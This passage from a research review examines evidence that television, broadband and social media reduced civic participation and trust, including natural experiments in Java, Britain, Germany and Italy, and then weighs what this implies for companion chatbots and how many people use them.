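Putnam used the General Social Survey, which has asked American adults about their memberships and their trust in others since the 1970s. He compared people who watched different amounts of television but were alike in education, income, age, race, place of residence, work status and gender. Each extra hour of viewing was associated with fewer memberships and less trust. By 1995, households with a television were watching over 50% more than in the 1950s. Putnam asked how much of the national decline in membership and trust this increase would explain if viewing had lowered both at the rate found in his comparison.

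He found the opposite pattern for newspapers. People who read newspapers more than average and watched television less than average belonged to 76% more organisations than people who did the reverse, and were 55% more trusting. But people chose their own media habits, and their memberships may have influenced those choices. A school board member, for example, has a reason to read the local paper and fewer free evenings for television.

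Putnam gave even more weight to generational change, which can lower average membership even if nobody leaves a group. Americans born in the early 1920s belonged to about 1.9 groups each, and those born in the late 1960s to about 1.1, after he adjusted for education. People born between 1910 and 1940 made up 62% of voters in 1960 and half that share in 1992. If everyone in that older generation had belonged to 1.9 groups and everyone else to 1.1, the average per voter would have fallen by about 15%, from 1.60 groups in 1960 to 1.35 in 1992.

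This explanation holds only if younger people don't catch up as they age. Putnam followed people born in the same years through surveys from 1972 to 1994 and found almost no sign that they joined more groups or became more trusting as they got older. He also found a smaller decline in the 1980s that affected all ages.

In his 2000 book, Putnam attributed about half of the decline to generational change and a quarter to television. He suspected that these causes overlapped, with television helping to make later generations different. In *The Public Vanishes*, the sociologist Paul Starr therefore considered it important to ask why the generations differed. He thought the explanation might be mostly political, because the Depression and the Second World War had made public life urgent, and it later came to seem remote and tainted.

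The dates also fit poorly with the idea that television shaped people in childhood. The decline Putnam describes begins with Americans born in the early 1930s. Someone born in 1932 turned 18 when barely a tenth of homes had a television, so it could have affected that person only as an adult.

### Two objections to blaming viewing hours

In *Does Television Erode Social Capital?* (1996), a reply to Putnam, the Harvard political scientist Pippa Norris argued that what people watch matters as well as how long they watch. Americans who watched a lot of television tended to be less active in civic life, but those who watched news and current affairs tended to be more active. She also pointed out that turnout and confidence in government had not fallen uniformly across advanced democracies, although all had television. In the later *Tuned Out Voters*, she argued that exposure to campaign information,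 including television news, strengthened civic engagement.

Norris's evidence also has a selection problem. People who already care about politics are more likely to watch the news, so the link between watching the news and participating doesn't show that the news makes people participate.

The political scientist Eric Uslaner argued in 1998 that pessimism, rather than television, was the real cause of low trust and participation. People who expect life to get worse are less inclined to trust strangers or work with them, and Uslaner found that television viewing had no significant effect once he accounted for optimism. This adjustment would be misleading if the "mean world" theory, which Putnam had discussed, is correct. It holds that heavy viewers come to overestimate crime and think worse of other people. If television makes people pessimistic, comparing only equally optimistic people hides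 part of its effect. We therefore can't tell from Uslaner's result whether pessimists watch more television or watching television makes people pessimistic.

Even the correlation between watching television and civic participation isn't always large. In *Mediating Public Participation*, a survey study of everyday media use, people who watched more television took only slightly fewer actions on issues that concerned them. The researchers saw little support for the idea that the media cause civic malaise.

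More surveys of this kind could not settle the argument. Researchers needed natural experiments, and they needed to separate three ways in which television might do harm:

- **Lost time:** an evening in front of the set is an evening away from the club.
- **Less political news:** viewers may give up newspapers and radio, learn less about politics and stop voting.
- **Effects of content:** programmes may change what viewers think of other people or of public life.

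### A Canadian town before and after television

In 1973, one town in British Columbia still had no television because it lay in a valley the signal didn't reach. The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and her fellow researchers called it Notel and compared it with two similar towns they called Unitel, which had one channel, and Multitel, which had four. They studied all three just before Notel got its first channel and again two years later, and published the results in *The Impact of Television* (1986).

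After television arrived in Notel, people of all ages took less part in social, recreational and community activities, according to Putnam. The before-and-after design deals with much of the selection problem, because residents had not chosen to live without a signal. The two comparison towns also help rule out region-wide changes as the cause.

These results are most relevant to lost time, since the researchers recorded attendance. But only one town gained television. If its most energetic organiser had moved away in those two years, or a large employer had cut jobs, attendance might have fallen anyway. Olken (2009) notes in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* that Putnam's 2000 book relied on this single study to show that television was a cause of falling participation.

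### Mountains and meetings in Java

Benjamin Olken, an economist at MIT, studied over 600 villages in East and Central Java, one of the most densely populated rural areas in the world. The average village had 179 community groups, or one for every fifteen adults. These included Koran study groups, neighbourhood associations, women's groups and savings clubs whose members pool money at each meeting and take turns receiving it.

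Mountains affected how many television channels many of these villages could receive. Most transmitters served the big cities, so a village with a clear line of sight to a city might receive several more channels than a nearby village behind a ridge. On average, households could receive about five of the nine channels Olken asked about. He compared places within the same district, about 33 kilometres across, and adjusted for elevation and distance to towns and cities.

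The comparison would fail if villages behind mountains had always been more or less sociable than others. To check, Olken tested whether reception was related to 24 characteristics of the villages, many of them recorded in 1990, before private television reached Java's villages. Three were, including whether a village had a social welfare group in 1990. None of the three relationships was still statistically significant after he dropped the two subdistricts (out of 155) with the most unusual reception for their district. He used this smaller sample for his main results, and the full sample gave similar ones.

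Each extra channel people could receive added about seven minutes of television a day. It also came with about seven more minutes of radio, presumably because the same mountains block both signals. Olken could not separate the effects of the two, so his results are about broadcasting in general, not only television.

| Outcome | Average | Change with one extra channel |
|---|---|---|
| Television and radio per day | 180 minutes | +14 minutes |
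| Social groups in the village | 179 | −7% |
| Meetings per adult in three months, from hamlet heads' reports | 11 | −11% |
| Types of group joined in by each adult, from their own reports | 4.3 | −4% |
| Meetings per adult in three months, from their own reports | 23 | −4% (not statistically significant) |
| Adults who say people in general can be trusted | 25% | −4 percentage points |

The results all point the same way, but they are stronger in the reports of hamlet heads, who listed every group in their part of the village, than in what villagers said about themselves. Villagers also reported about twice as many meetings as the hamlet heads' figures imply.

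The largest decline was in groups connected with local government, such as neighbourhood associations, school committees and volunteer teams that maintain shared facilities. For each extra channel, 14% fewer groups ran savings clubs. Health groups and women's groups seemed unaffected, and religious groups showed no clear change.

Olken asked villagers about visits to and from friends and neighbours in the previous week. If anything, those with better reception made and received fewer visits, so they do not appear to have been swapping formal meetings for evenings watching television with friends. The decline was strongest for visits involving households without a television. Olken suggests that people with sets preferred to stay in and watch them, which would mean that their neighbours lost company without watching anything themselves.

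The fall in trust is harder to attribute to lost time alone. People who attend fewer meetings have fewer chances to learn that others keep their promises, so lower trust could follow from lower attendance. But trust in the president of Indonesia also fell, by about three percentage points per channel, although villagers didn't meet him at local groups such as savings clubs. Trust in people from the same neighbourhood fell by only about one point, which could easily be due to chance. Olken concludes that broadcasting changed people's attitudes as well as how they spent their time. His data can't show whether particular programmes were responsible.

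### Evidence from the rest of Indonesia

Comparing villages at a single point in time can miss lasting differences between them, so Olken also used national surveys from before and after private television spread. Until 1993, most of Indonesia had only the government channel. By 2003, many places also had several private channels, while others still had few.

Just over half of the people surveyed had taken part in at least one of six kinds of organisation in the past three months. Each additional television channel reduced that share by 2.4 percentage points. When Olken used only the differences in reception that mountains caused, the estimate rose to 8 points. Both estimates support the finding from Java, but the gap between them leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

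The national data have other weaknesses. They record only whether village heads said each channel could be received at all, not whether the signal was clear enough to watch. When Olken tried this cruder measure in the Javanese villages, it had no detectable relationship with either viewing or the number of groups. The national decline also came largely from religious groups and mutual burial societies, whereas the decline in Java was mainly in non-religious groups.

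Group activities also became more common while television spread. The surveys asked whether each village had sports, arts, public service and youth activities. The average village had 2.8 of these four types in 1990 and 3.2 in 2003. Television seems to have slightly slowed this growth in places with more channels.

### What an hour of broadcasting cost in meetings

In the working paper version of *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, Olken (2006) estimated that each extra hour of viewing or listening reduced the time villagers spent in group meetings by 0.14 to 0.16 hours, or roughly nine minutes. The published article omits this estimate, but it is easy to reconstruct.

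In the working paper, an extra channel added about ten minutes of television and radio a day, or fifteen hours over three months. The average adult attended eleven meetings in that time, and an extra channel reduced attendance by 11%. Olken assumed that a meeting lasted two hours, so the loss was about 2.4 hours (11 × 2 × 0.11), or 0.16 hours for each extra hour of television and radio. A second estimate, which used only differences in reception caused by mountains, was 0.14 hours.

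The published article gives a higher figure for extra viewing and listening, fourteen minutes a day, or about 21 hours over three months. The decline in attendance is still 11%, so the same calculation gives just under seven minutes less time in meetings for each extra hour of television or radio. The figure based on villagers' own reports of attendance is about five minutes, though that decline was not statistically significant.

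All of these figures are based on the assumption that the average meeting lasted two hours, and would be half as large if it lasted one. They are also based on the assumption that time spent on broadcasting caused the whole decline in attendance, although some people may have stayed away because they trusted their neighbours less.

Even at the highest estimate, less than a fifth of the extra viewing and listening time replaced time at group meetings. Some of the rest may have replaced sleep, chores or other leisure, and people can listen to the radio while they work. Olken had no complete time-use diaries, so he couldn't determine what else villagers gave up.

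### Fewer people at meetings, but no worse roads

Putnam's work on Italy implies that villages with fewer groups and less trust should be worse governed. Olken was unusually well placed to test this because every village in his survey was about to build a road with money from a national programme that the World Bank financed. Each village planned its road at public meetings and held three more where the builders had to account for the money.

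Olken's team attended these meetings and recorded who came. Each extra channel reduced attendance by about 3%. The decline was clearest among insiders, such as village officials, members of the project team and informal leaders. But about as many people spoke in villages with better reception as in those with poorer reception. Attendees were also about as likely to raise a problem related to corruption, and to take serious action such as replacing a supplier or asking for an outside audit.

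Engineers then measured what each road had really cost. They dug samples out of it to see how much material it contained, checked prices with local suppliers and asked villagers what they had been paid. The gap between this cost and the village's accounts averaged about 24%. Villages with more channels had slightly smaller gaps, the opposite of what Putnam's theory predicts. That difference was no longer statistically significant when Olken changed which places he included, so the safest reading is that television did not make corruption worse.

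This result fits an earlier experiment in the same villages, in which Olken randomly chose some villages to receive extra invitations to the accountability meetings. The invitations had no significant effect on missing money, so it's less surprising that losing a few attendees didn't increase it. Perhaps the people who still came were the ones who would have noticed a problem. The national programme's rules may also have kept standards up regardless of attendance.

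A road project is only a small part of village government, though. It has a budget, a deadline and officials above the village who can check the accounts. Neighbourhood associations and school committees often have none of these and depend more on people's willingness to turn up. They were among the groups that declined most. Television therefore weakened some civic institutions in Java, if these groups count as such, even though the roads were no worse.

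### Television, newspapers and American voters

Olken could not study voting, because 99% of the villagers he surveyed said they had voted in the last national parliamentary election. The best evidence on turnout comes from the United States, in the economist Matthew Gentzkow's 2006 paper *Television and Voter Turnout*.

Television reached some American cities years before others, partly because the federal regulator stopped issuing new station licences between 1948 and 1952. Gentzkow used this difference in timing to test whether television lowered voter turnout. He found that turnout started to fall earlier in places that got television earlier, and estimated that television accounted for between a quarter and a half of the total decline in turnout since the 1950s.

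This is the same range as Putnam's estimate but doesn't confirm it, because Putnam was trying to explain memberships and trust. He distinguished political participation, which concerns people's relations with political institutions, from social capital, which concerns their relations with one another. Someone can vote in every election without knowing any neighbours. Olken notes that economists have not been able to use the spread of American television to study social groups in the same way, because detailed records of participation from the 1950s and earlier are scarce.

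Gentzkow thought television lowered turnout mainly by drawing people away from political news. When a station opened, newspaper reading and radio listening fell sharply, and people's knowledge of politics fell too. Knowledge and turnout both fell most in midterm elections to Congress, which newspapers covered at length and early television hardly covered.

Lost time doesn't easily explain that pattern. Voting takes about as long in a midterm election as in a presidential one, and few people watch too much television to spare an hour every two years. The pattern also supports Norris's point that what people watch matters, although here the damage came from what they stopped reading and hearing.

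### What Italian entertainment television left behind

Silvio Berlusconi's private network, Mediaset, spread across Italy in stages in the early 1980s. It broadcast only entertainment, and Berlusconi did not stand for election until 1994. *Voting Alone?* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2013) compared municipalities that could watch Mediaset before 1985 with those that got it later. When a municipality got access depended on the order in which the network expanded and on terrain that affected its signal.

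In 1994, Berlusconi's party did one to two percentage points better in the places that had received Mediaset early. The network showed no news in its early years, so it can't have won these votes by campaigning for him then. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019), the published version of the study, reports that the effect persisted for five elections. Most of it came from the heaviest viewers, the very young and the elderly.

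Durante and colleagues found that people exposed to entertainment television as children were less civic-minded as adults. This gives some support to Putnam's suspicion that television could have a lasting effect on a generation. These people were also less cognitively sophisticated, which the researchers argued made them more receptive to Berlusconi's rhetoric. Votes for populist parties are not themselves evidence of civic decline, because the people who cast them may be just as active as those who vote for rival parties.

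Their explanation is open to dispute. In *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Angelucci and De Sio (2023) propose that the programmes influenced viewers by promoting particular values, not by making them less sophisticated or less connected to others. Television could also have taken time from other activities. A child who watches three hours of game shows has less time to read, do homework or play with other children, and any of these might affect how civic-minded the child becomes. The comparison between municipalities shows that early access to the network mattered, but it can't by itself separate the effect of what children watched from the effect of what they gave up to watch it.

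### How far the television evidence goes

Olken's study of Javanese villages provides the strongest evidence that broadcasting reduces association membership, and the Canadian study and the Indonesian national surveys support it. On trust in other people, Olken's result is almost the only one from a study that comes close to establishing cause. A replication in another country would help a great deal, particularly if it could separate the effects of television from those of radio.

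None of these studies directly tests Putnam's claim about American clubs, so his estimate still depends on comparing people who chose to watch different amounts of television. Television probably contributed to the American decline, since it reduced participation in the places where researchers could study it more rigorously, but the evidence doesn't show whether it caused half of the decline, a quarter or much less. People in a Javanese village in 2003 attended a meeting nearly every week, so they had more participation to lose than people in most American suburbs.

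There is even less evidence on whether lower participation damages public institutions. Olken's study of road projects is the only direct test here, and it found no harm. Gentzkow's study of voters and Durante and colleagues' study of Italians show that television can change political behaviour, but in both cases it may have done so without first weakening people's ties to each other.

In *Media and Social Capital*, Campante, Durante and Tesei (2021) reviewed the economic research and concluded that a media technology's effects depend on whether it carries information or entertainment, how well it helps people co-ordinate and what networks it creates. Television in these studies brought a lot of entertainment into the home but gave viewers no way to contact one another. Home internet, which economists have studied using similar chance differences in location, offered even more entertainment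 but also let people organise a meeting without leaving the house.

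## What home internet did to civic participation and friendship

In 1995 and 1996, Robert Kraut and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave 93 Pittsburgh families a computer and an internet connection and began following their social lives. They reported in *Internet paradox* (1998) that people who used the internet more had become slightly lonelier and less involved with others. By 2001 they had followed the families for longer and found that most of these losses had disappeared. If the effects of chatbots follow the same course, studies of new users will exaggerate the lasting harm.

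### How the Pittsburgh results reversed

The first study covered 169 people in 73 of the households during their first year or two online. Software recorded how long they spent online, how much email they sent and which websites they visited. The researchers also surveyed participants before they went online and again in May 1997. Heavier users ended up with smaller social circles, both in Pittsburgh and further away, and talked less with their families. They also reported more loneliness, stress and symptoms of depression. Kraut's team called this a paradox because the families used the internet mainly to communicate, which usually does people good.

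The team recruited these families through high-school journalism programmes and community development organisations. The families began with stronger social ties than most Americans, so they had more to lose. Few of their friends and relatives were online yet, so an hour of email in 1996 probably did little for their existing friendships.

In *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues added a third survey in February 1998, two to three years after the families first went online, and analysed the 208 people who had completed at least two of the three. Over the longer period, heavier use was no longer associated with smaller social circles or less family conversation. In the first 12 to 18 months, loneliness and symptoms of depression had both risen with use. Afterwards, loneliness was unrelated to use, and symptoms of depression fell as use rose. Only the link between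 use and stress lasted. Kraut told Carnegie Mellon News (2001) that the internet had become "a better place to be and live" than it was in 1995.

The team also attempted a randomised trial. They recruited more than 400 people from 216 households that had recently bought a computer or a television, and offered free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers. The other half got money instead. Within six months, 84% of the households without free service had gone online anyway, compared with 94% of those with it. With almost no difference in access between the groups, the researchers went back to comparing heavier users with lighter ones, this time over a year.

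| Outcome | Coefficient for internet use |
|---|---|
| Size of distant social circle | +0.15 |
| Size of local social circle | +0.12 |
| Face-to-face contact with friends and family | +0.09 |
| Trust in people | +0.07 |
| Involvement in community activities | +0.03 (not statistically significant at the usual level) |
| Knowledge of the Pittsburgh area | −0.03 |
| Wish to stay in the Pittsburgh area | −0.13 |

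These coefficients are better evidence of direction than of size. A coefficient of 0.01 for stress was statistically significant but one of 0.03 for community activities was not, which suggests that the outcomes were measured on different scales.

The two declines at the bottom of the table matter for civic institutions because these are mostly local. Someone who knows less about the area and is more willing to leave has less reason to join a school committee. Even so, heavier users did not become less involved in community activities. Watching television was the only home activity that declined overall as people got internet access. Much of their time online may therefore have replaced television, which already kept them at home.

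Extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely and got more involved in their communities, while introverts who used it more became lonelier. Kiesler and colleagues had proposed that isolated people might benefit most, because they could find company online that they lacked nearby, or that sociable people might, because they had more friends and more skill at keeping in touch with them. The results favoured the second possibility, which they called "rich get richer". The survey of vocational students described earlier found a similar pattern with chatbots.

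None of this shows that the internet caused the changes. People chose how much to use it, and some might have sent more email because their social lives were picking up. Participants in the second study also reported their own use, and their answers correlated only moderately with the automatic records (0.55 and 0.42).

### British homes near and far from the telephone exchange

The layout of Britain's telephone network allowed a stronger test. In the 1930s, engineers ran copper wires from local telephone exchanges to people's homes. The length of the wire didn't affect phone calls, but broadband loses about half its speed over the first two kilometres. When broadband spread in the 2000s, people near an exchange could get a fast connection, while people further out in the same area got a slow one or none. Most customers didn't know that distance mattered, so few would have chosen their homes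 with it in mind.

*Broadband Internet and social capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) matched a map of telephone exchanges with two linked surveys that followed the same people from the 1990s to 2017. About 20,000 people answered questions about associations. The paper treated 2005 as the start of mass broadband because coverage rose from 18% in 2004 to almost 80% in 2010. It then tested whether participation changed differently after 2005 among people who lived closer to an exchange.

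This design compares each person with their own past, so a lasting difference between people, such as between sociable villagers and reserved city-dwellers, can't produce the result. Geraci and colleagues also allowed each neighbourhood of about 6,000 households to have its own steady trend. Before 2005, distance from the exchange did not predict changes in participation, as we would expect if distance mattered only because of broadband.

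The average home was 2.4 kilometres from its exchange. The table shows the estimated effect of living 1.8 kilometres closer, which is one standard deviation. A person counts as taking part if they belonged to an organisation or joined in its activities.

| Kind of organisation | Average share taking part | Relative fall for people 1.8 km closer |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the six kinds below | 28.2% | 4.7% |
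| Political parties | 2.8% | 19% |
| Voluntary service groups | 5.2% | 10.3% |
| Trade unions | 15.4% | 3.6% (weaker evidence) |
| Professional associations | 7.8% | No clear change |
| Environmental groups | 3.4% | No clear change |
| Scouts and guides | 1.9% | No clear change |

The 19% fall for political parties amounts to only about half a percentage point because so few people belonged to parties. The falls for voluntary groups and trade unions are also about half a point each. Across all six kinds of organisation, the share of people taking part fell by about 1.3 points. Geraci and colleagues estimate that faster connections reduced the number of participants by about 450,000, or less than 1% of the country's residents. Losing a fifth of its members could still be serious for a small party branch.

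The overall effect was 4.9% in 2005–2008 and 4.1% in 2010–2017, so it neither faded like the losses in Pittsburgh nor grew as social media spread. The decline in parties was slightly larger in the later period, while the decline in voluntary groups was no longer statistically significant.

Geraci and colleagues think fast internet competed for people's leisure time. It had no clear effect on professional associations, which supports this explanation because people often attend those as part of their jobs. Scouting and environmental work also showed no clear decline, even though they take up leisure time, but so few people took part in them that the study could easily have missed a decline.

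People who lived 1.8 kilometres closer to an exchange were only about 0.9 percentage points more likely to report having broadband, yet they were 1.3 points less likely to take part in an organisation. Getting broadband can't explain the whole difference in participation, because the difference in access is smaller. Unless the access figures are wrong, at least part of the effect must have come from people who would have had broadband anyway but used it more because it was faster. The access figures may well be wrong, since many respondents didn't know what kind of connection they had.

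Friendship held up better than civic participation. Geraci and colleagues found no significant change in how often people met friends, talked to neighbours, or went to the cinema, concerts or the theatre. On average, 46% of people met friends at least once or twice a week. For people living 1.8 kilometres closer to an exchange, the margin of error rules out a fall in that share of more than about one percentage point. But someone who went from seeing friends most days to once a week would still have counted as unchanged. The data on friends also end in 2008, when few people used social media heavily.

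Social trust didn't fall detectably either, unlike in Olken's study of Java. Geraci and colleagues suggest that trust changes slowly and depends less on how people spend their time. The trust data also end in 2008, so the British data can't show whether a decade of lower participation eventually made people less trusting.

### A telephone network that cut off East Germans

A German study found no such harm. After reunification, the state telephone company had to build a modern network in East Germany and chose the most advanced technology available, a type of optical fibre, for 213 areas with about 11% of the region's households. A few years later, these areas were stuck with very slow internet because the standard German broadband technology needed copper wires and wouldn't work on the new network.

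*Surfing Alone?* (Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann, 2014) compared about 3,000 East Germans by whether they had lived in the fibre areas in 2001. By 2008, those from the fibre areas were 8 percentage points less likely to have broadband at home. The two groups had been similar in income, education and age, and those in the fibre areas had been no less socially active before broadband arrived.

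People in the fibre areas scored about 0.11 standard deviations lower on an index of social capital that combined cultural outings, socialising, volunteering, political activity and interest in politics. This is the opposite of what we would expect if broadband weakened social capital. The difference was clearest for going to the theatre or exhibitions and for interest in politics.

Bauernschuster and colleagues used this gap to estimate that getting broadband raised a person's index score by 1.3 standard deviations. That would move an average person into the top tenth of the population, which is hard to believe. The estimate is also very uncertain, ranging from a small loss (0.16 standard deviations) to a very large gain. It is reasonable evidence against a large overall loss of social capital but poor evidence of a benefit.

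Election records gave a more precise estimate, which rules out a fall in turnout of more than 0.19 percentage points for every ten-point rise in the share of households that could get broadband. Deutsche Telekom, the successor to the company that built the network, supplied data for the study and partly funded it.

Bauernschuster and colleagues also followed a larger sample from across Germany between 2001 and 2008. Those who got broadband came to volunteer slightly more than those who didn't. The only negative estimate was for socialising with friends and relatives. This is almost the reverse of the British pattern. However, people chose whether to get broadband, and changes in their lives could have affected both that choice and their social activities.

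### Why the British and German results differ

Geraci and colleagues suggest that people in Britain and Germany used the internet differently. In a 2005 survey, 61% of British internet users had shopped online in the previous three months, compared with 31% of German users. German users were more likely to have taken an online course or looked up health information. Germans also did more voluntary work in some kinds of club before broadband spread, so they may have had more use for a tool that helped them organise.

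The evidence for this explanation is thin. British users rated online games and music only slightly more important than Germans did, at 2.4 against 2.2 on a scale up to five, and it isn't obvious why buying books online would stop people from volunteering. These figures also describe Germany as a whole, while the fibre mistake affected only the east. Earlier research cited by Bauernschuster and colleagues found that the internet reduced turnout in West Germany, so if Germans' online habits protected civic life, they apparently didn't protect voting there.

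Another possible reason is that the two studies measured different things. The British figures count anyone who belongs to an organisation, including people who never go to meetings. In a 2002 survey, 2.8% of British respondents were members of a political party, but only 0.9% had taken part in party activities in the past year. For trade unions, the figures were 15% and 2.5%. Some of the British decline could therefore be inactive members who stopped paying their subscriptions. German respondents were asked how often they volunteered or took part in politics, so their answers wouldn't have reflected a lapsed subscription. This explanation works less well for voluntary service groups, whose members are more likely to be active.

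The simplest explanation is that the German study was too small. It could rule out a large collapse in social capital, but it could easily have missed a decline in volunteering of the size found in Britain. The British study is stronger evidence on association membership because it followed many more people and reported each kind of organisation separately. Neither the British study nor the East German comparison found that broadband made people see less of their friends.

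The effects of a technology can change over time. According to Geraci and colleagues, research in Italy found that broadband reduced political engagement at first, but that social media later revived interest in public affairs and encouraged new kinds of political participation that bypassed traditional organisations. Party membership figures alone would not have captured this recovery.

### What people did without Facebook

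People use broadband for many activities, from playing chess to filing taxes, so studies of access can't show which activity takes them away from other people. Deactivation experiments can test one service at a time. The economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues had a randomly chosen group of Facebook users switch off their accounts for four weeks. They report in LSE Business Review (2020) that 90% of the group stayed off throughout.

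People who left Facebook gained an average of an hour a day. They spent the extra time offline, partly with friends and family and partly watching television. So although Facebook is meant to connect people, it had replaced some of the time they spent together. Each hour on Facebook meant less than an hour lost with friends and family, because some of that time would have gone to television.

This is compatible with the British finding that broadband didn't affect friendship, because that survey's broad question would have missed a few extra hours with friends whom people already saw every week.

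The implications for civic life are mixed. People who left Facebook for four weeks spent 15% less time on news, or about eight minutes a day, and did worse on a news quiz, but their attitudes became less polarised. Geraci and colleagues cite another randomised experiment, by Mosquera and others, in which social media also spread political information and interest in politics. Four weeks is too short to tell whether people who leave Facebook would rejoin a choir or stand for a parish council.

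### How far television and the internet can predict the effects of chatbots

Companion chatbots share some features with television and others with the internet, and a few features are new.

| Feature | Television | Home internet | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills time at home | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Puts users in touch with other people | No | Yes | No |
| Becomes more useful when friends get it | No | Yes | No |
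| Can help someone find a club or plan a meeting | A little | Yes | Yes |
| Holds a conversation without another person | No | Mostly not | Yes |
| Remembers what a user confided and responds with sympathy | No | Only through other people | Yes |

The second and third rows make it risky to take comfort from the Pittsburgh reversal. Between 1995 and 1998, the number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled. Kiesler and colleagues thought this was one reason the early harm disappeared, because people could now keep in touch with more of their friends and relatives online. Chatbots don't become better for keeping in touch as more people use them. If Nora's sister also starts confiding in a chatbot, Nora gains nobody to talk to, and her sister may ring less often.

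The harm might instead have faded because people got used to the internet and fitted it around the rest of their lives, which could happen with chatbots too. Kiesler and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations by following the same families, because the families gained experience while the internet was changing. But the people in the second study did well in 1998 and 1999, when many of them had only just gone online. This suggests that changes in the internet mattered more than experience, although the second group also included fewer computer novices at the start.

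The British evidence on friendship doesn't apply well to companion chatbots either. Broadband took up people's time but also gave them new ways to reach their friends, and these effects may have cancelled out. A companion chatbot takes up time without helping users reach their friends, unless it prompts them to contact people.

The findings on associations are more relevant. Television reduced participation in Javanese village groups, and broadband reduced it in Britain, even though broadband let people reply and television did not. Both made staying at home more attractive. Clubs may be especially vulnerable to this because they meet at fixed times and can usually manage without any one member, whereas a friend will notice an absence and may suggest another evening. Chatbots could have the same effect if they increase the total time people spend entertaining themselves at home. If people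 mainly use them in place of television or social media, the risk to clubs is smaller.

In the British study, civic participation fell without any detectable loss of friendship, which also complicates the four-link chain from chatbots to weaker institutions. Even if a trial finds that chatbot users still see their friends, they might be less involved in clubs and political parties, so researchers need to ask about those separately.

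They would also need very large samples. A simple trial would need about 18,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in participation from 28.2% to 26.9%, the size of the British effect. Zhao and colleagues' AI deactivation experiment had 625 people in total. Natural experiments can be large enough, but the British method wouldn't work for chatbots, because a text conversation needs so little data that even a slow connection can carry it.

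There is no good precedent for a machine that people confide in. We can't learn from the history of television and the internet whether people who get sympathy from a chatbot will want less of it from friends, or will find it harder to put up with stubborn neighbours on a committee. That history is more useful for judging what happens when a technology takes up time people could have spent on civic life. Television and the internet reached most homes and filled hours of the day, but the effects of that lost time on civic life were modest. Chatbots could do similar damage in this way only if a large share of the population spent a substantial part of their free time talking to them.

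## How many people use chatbots for company, and how heavily

In February 2026, about 4% of American adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% used them for emotional support or advice, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Other recent surveys give figures as high as a third, mainly because the researchers counted more kinds of use or surveyed people who were keener on AI.

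The 4% is a rough ceiling on how much companionship use could have reduced association membership so far. If all these people had left every club, union and party they belonged to, and had been as likely to belong as anyone else, national membership would have fallen by 4%. That is slightly less than the 4.7% fall that Geraci and colleagues found among Britons living closer to a telephone exchange. Most users have surely not withdrawn like this, so the real loss must be far smaller, unless it spreads to people who don't use chatbots. Including everyone who seeks emotional support or advice from chatbots would raise the ceiling to roughly 10%.

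### Why surveys range from 4% to 33%

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, conducted in spring 2025 before a trial in which participants talked to an AI. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. It is unclear whether the 8% includes the daily users, so between 8% and 12% did so at least once a week.

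That December, Enock and Margetts surveyed another 2,002 UK adults for *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026). Of the 68% who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% used them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, or about 21% of everyone surveyed. In the United States, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University classed 27% of adults who use the internet as "AI companion users".

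| Survey | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, UK, spring 2025 | Companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year | 33% |
| Enock and Margetts, UK, December 2025 | Personal and emotional support, among weekly chatbot users | 31% (about 21% of the sample) |
| Gottfried and colleagues, US, February 2026 | Emotional support or advice, ever | 10% |
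| Gottfried and colleagues, US, February 2026 | Companionship, ever | 4% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, US, May 2026 | Any of seven social or personal uses, including amusement | 27% of internet users |

Pew asked chatbot users whether they ever used chatbots for companionship, and asked separately about emotional support or advice. Kirk and colleagues combined companionship, support and social interaction. Enock and Margetts gave "asking for help with important decisions" as an example of personal and emotional support, so someone who asked ChatGPT whether to change jobs could have said yes.

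Elon University uses the broadest definition. Its report, *The Rise of AI Companions* (a different work from the 2025 paper of the same name), counts people who use AI for amusement or advice on personal matters, as well as those who want romantic chat or company when lonely. In Pew's survey, 25% of all adults used chatbots for fun or entertainment, so amusement alone could account for most of Elon's 27%. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 67% of these "companion users" had sought health and lifestyle advice and 41% help with their finances. Many of them may never have thought of a chatbot as company.

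The choice of respondents also affects the results. Both British teams recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Almost 93% of Enock and Margetts's respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. Enock and Margetts warn that their sample is probably more comfortable with technology than the general public. Kirk and colleagues' participants may have been even keener on AI, since they were joining a study that involved talking to one every weekday for a month.

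After a rough correction, the British and American figures are similar. Ipsos found that 35% of UK adults used chatbots at least weekly. If 31% of them sought personal and emotional support, as in Enock and Margetts's sample, that would be about 11% of UK adults, close to Pew's 10% for Americans. This estimate assumes that weekly users on Prolific resemble other weekly users, and it leaves out people who use chatbots less often.

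Pew's figures are the best available for adults because its panel aims to represent the whole population, and some members answered by telephone instead of online. But after refusals and dropouts at every stage of recruitment, the cumulative response rate was only 3%, which weighting can't fully make up for. Some people may also be reluctant to admit, even on an online form, that they talk to a chatbot for company, which would make the 4% too low.

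### Few people use dedicated companion apps

Of the 2,028 people surveyed, 33% had used AI for company or support in the past year. Kirk and colleagues write that 5% used AI designed for companionship and 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. These two percentages cover only people who reported some companionship use, according to a chart caption in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which presents the same survey. About 1.7% of the whole sample, or some 33 people, had therefore used AI designed for companionship, and about 22% had used a general-purpose assistant for company or support.

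Pew's results also suggest that dedicated apps have few adult users. Only 3% of American adults said they used Character.AI, for any purpose.

Enock and Margetts got a much higher figure, with 20.2% of their sample saying they had used an AI companion at least once. They defined an AI companion as a chatbot designed for emotional support, friendship and conversation, on a platform such as Character.AI or Replika. Both British surveys recruited from the same website, and growth in use between spring and December 2025 can hardly explain a twelvefold difference between them.

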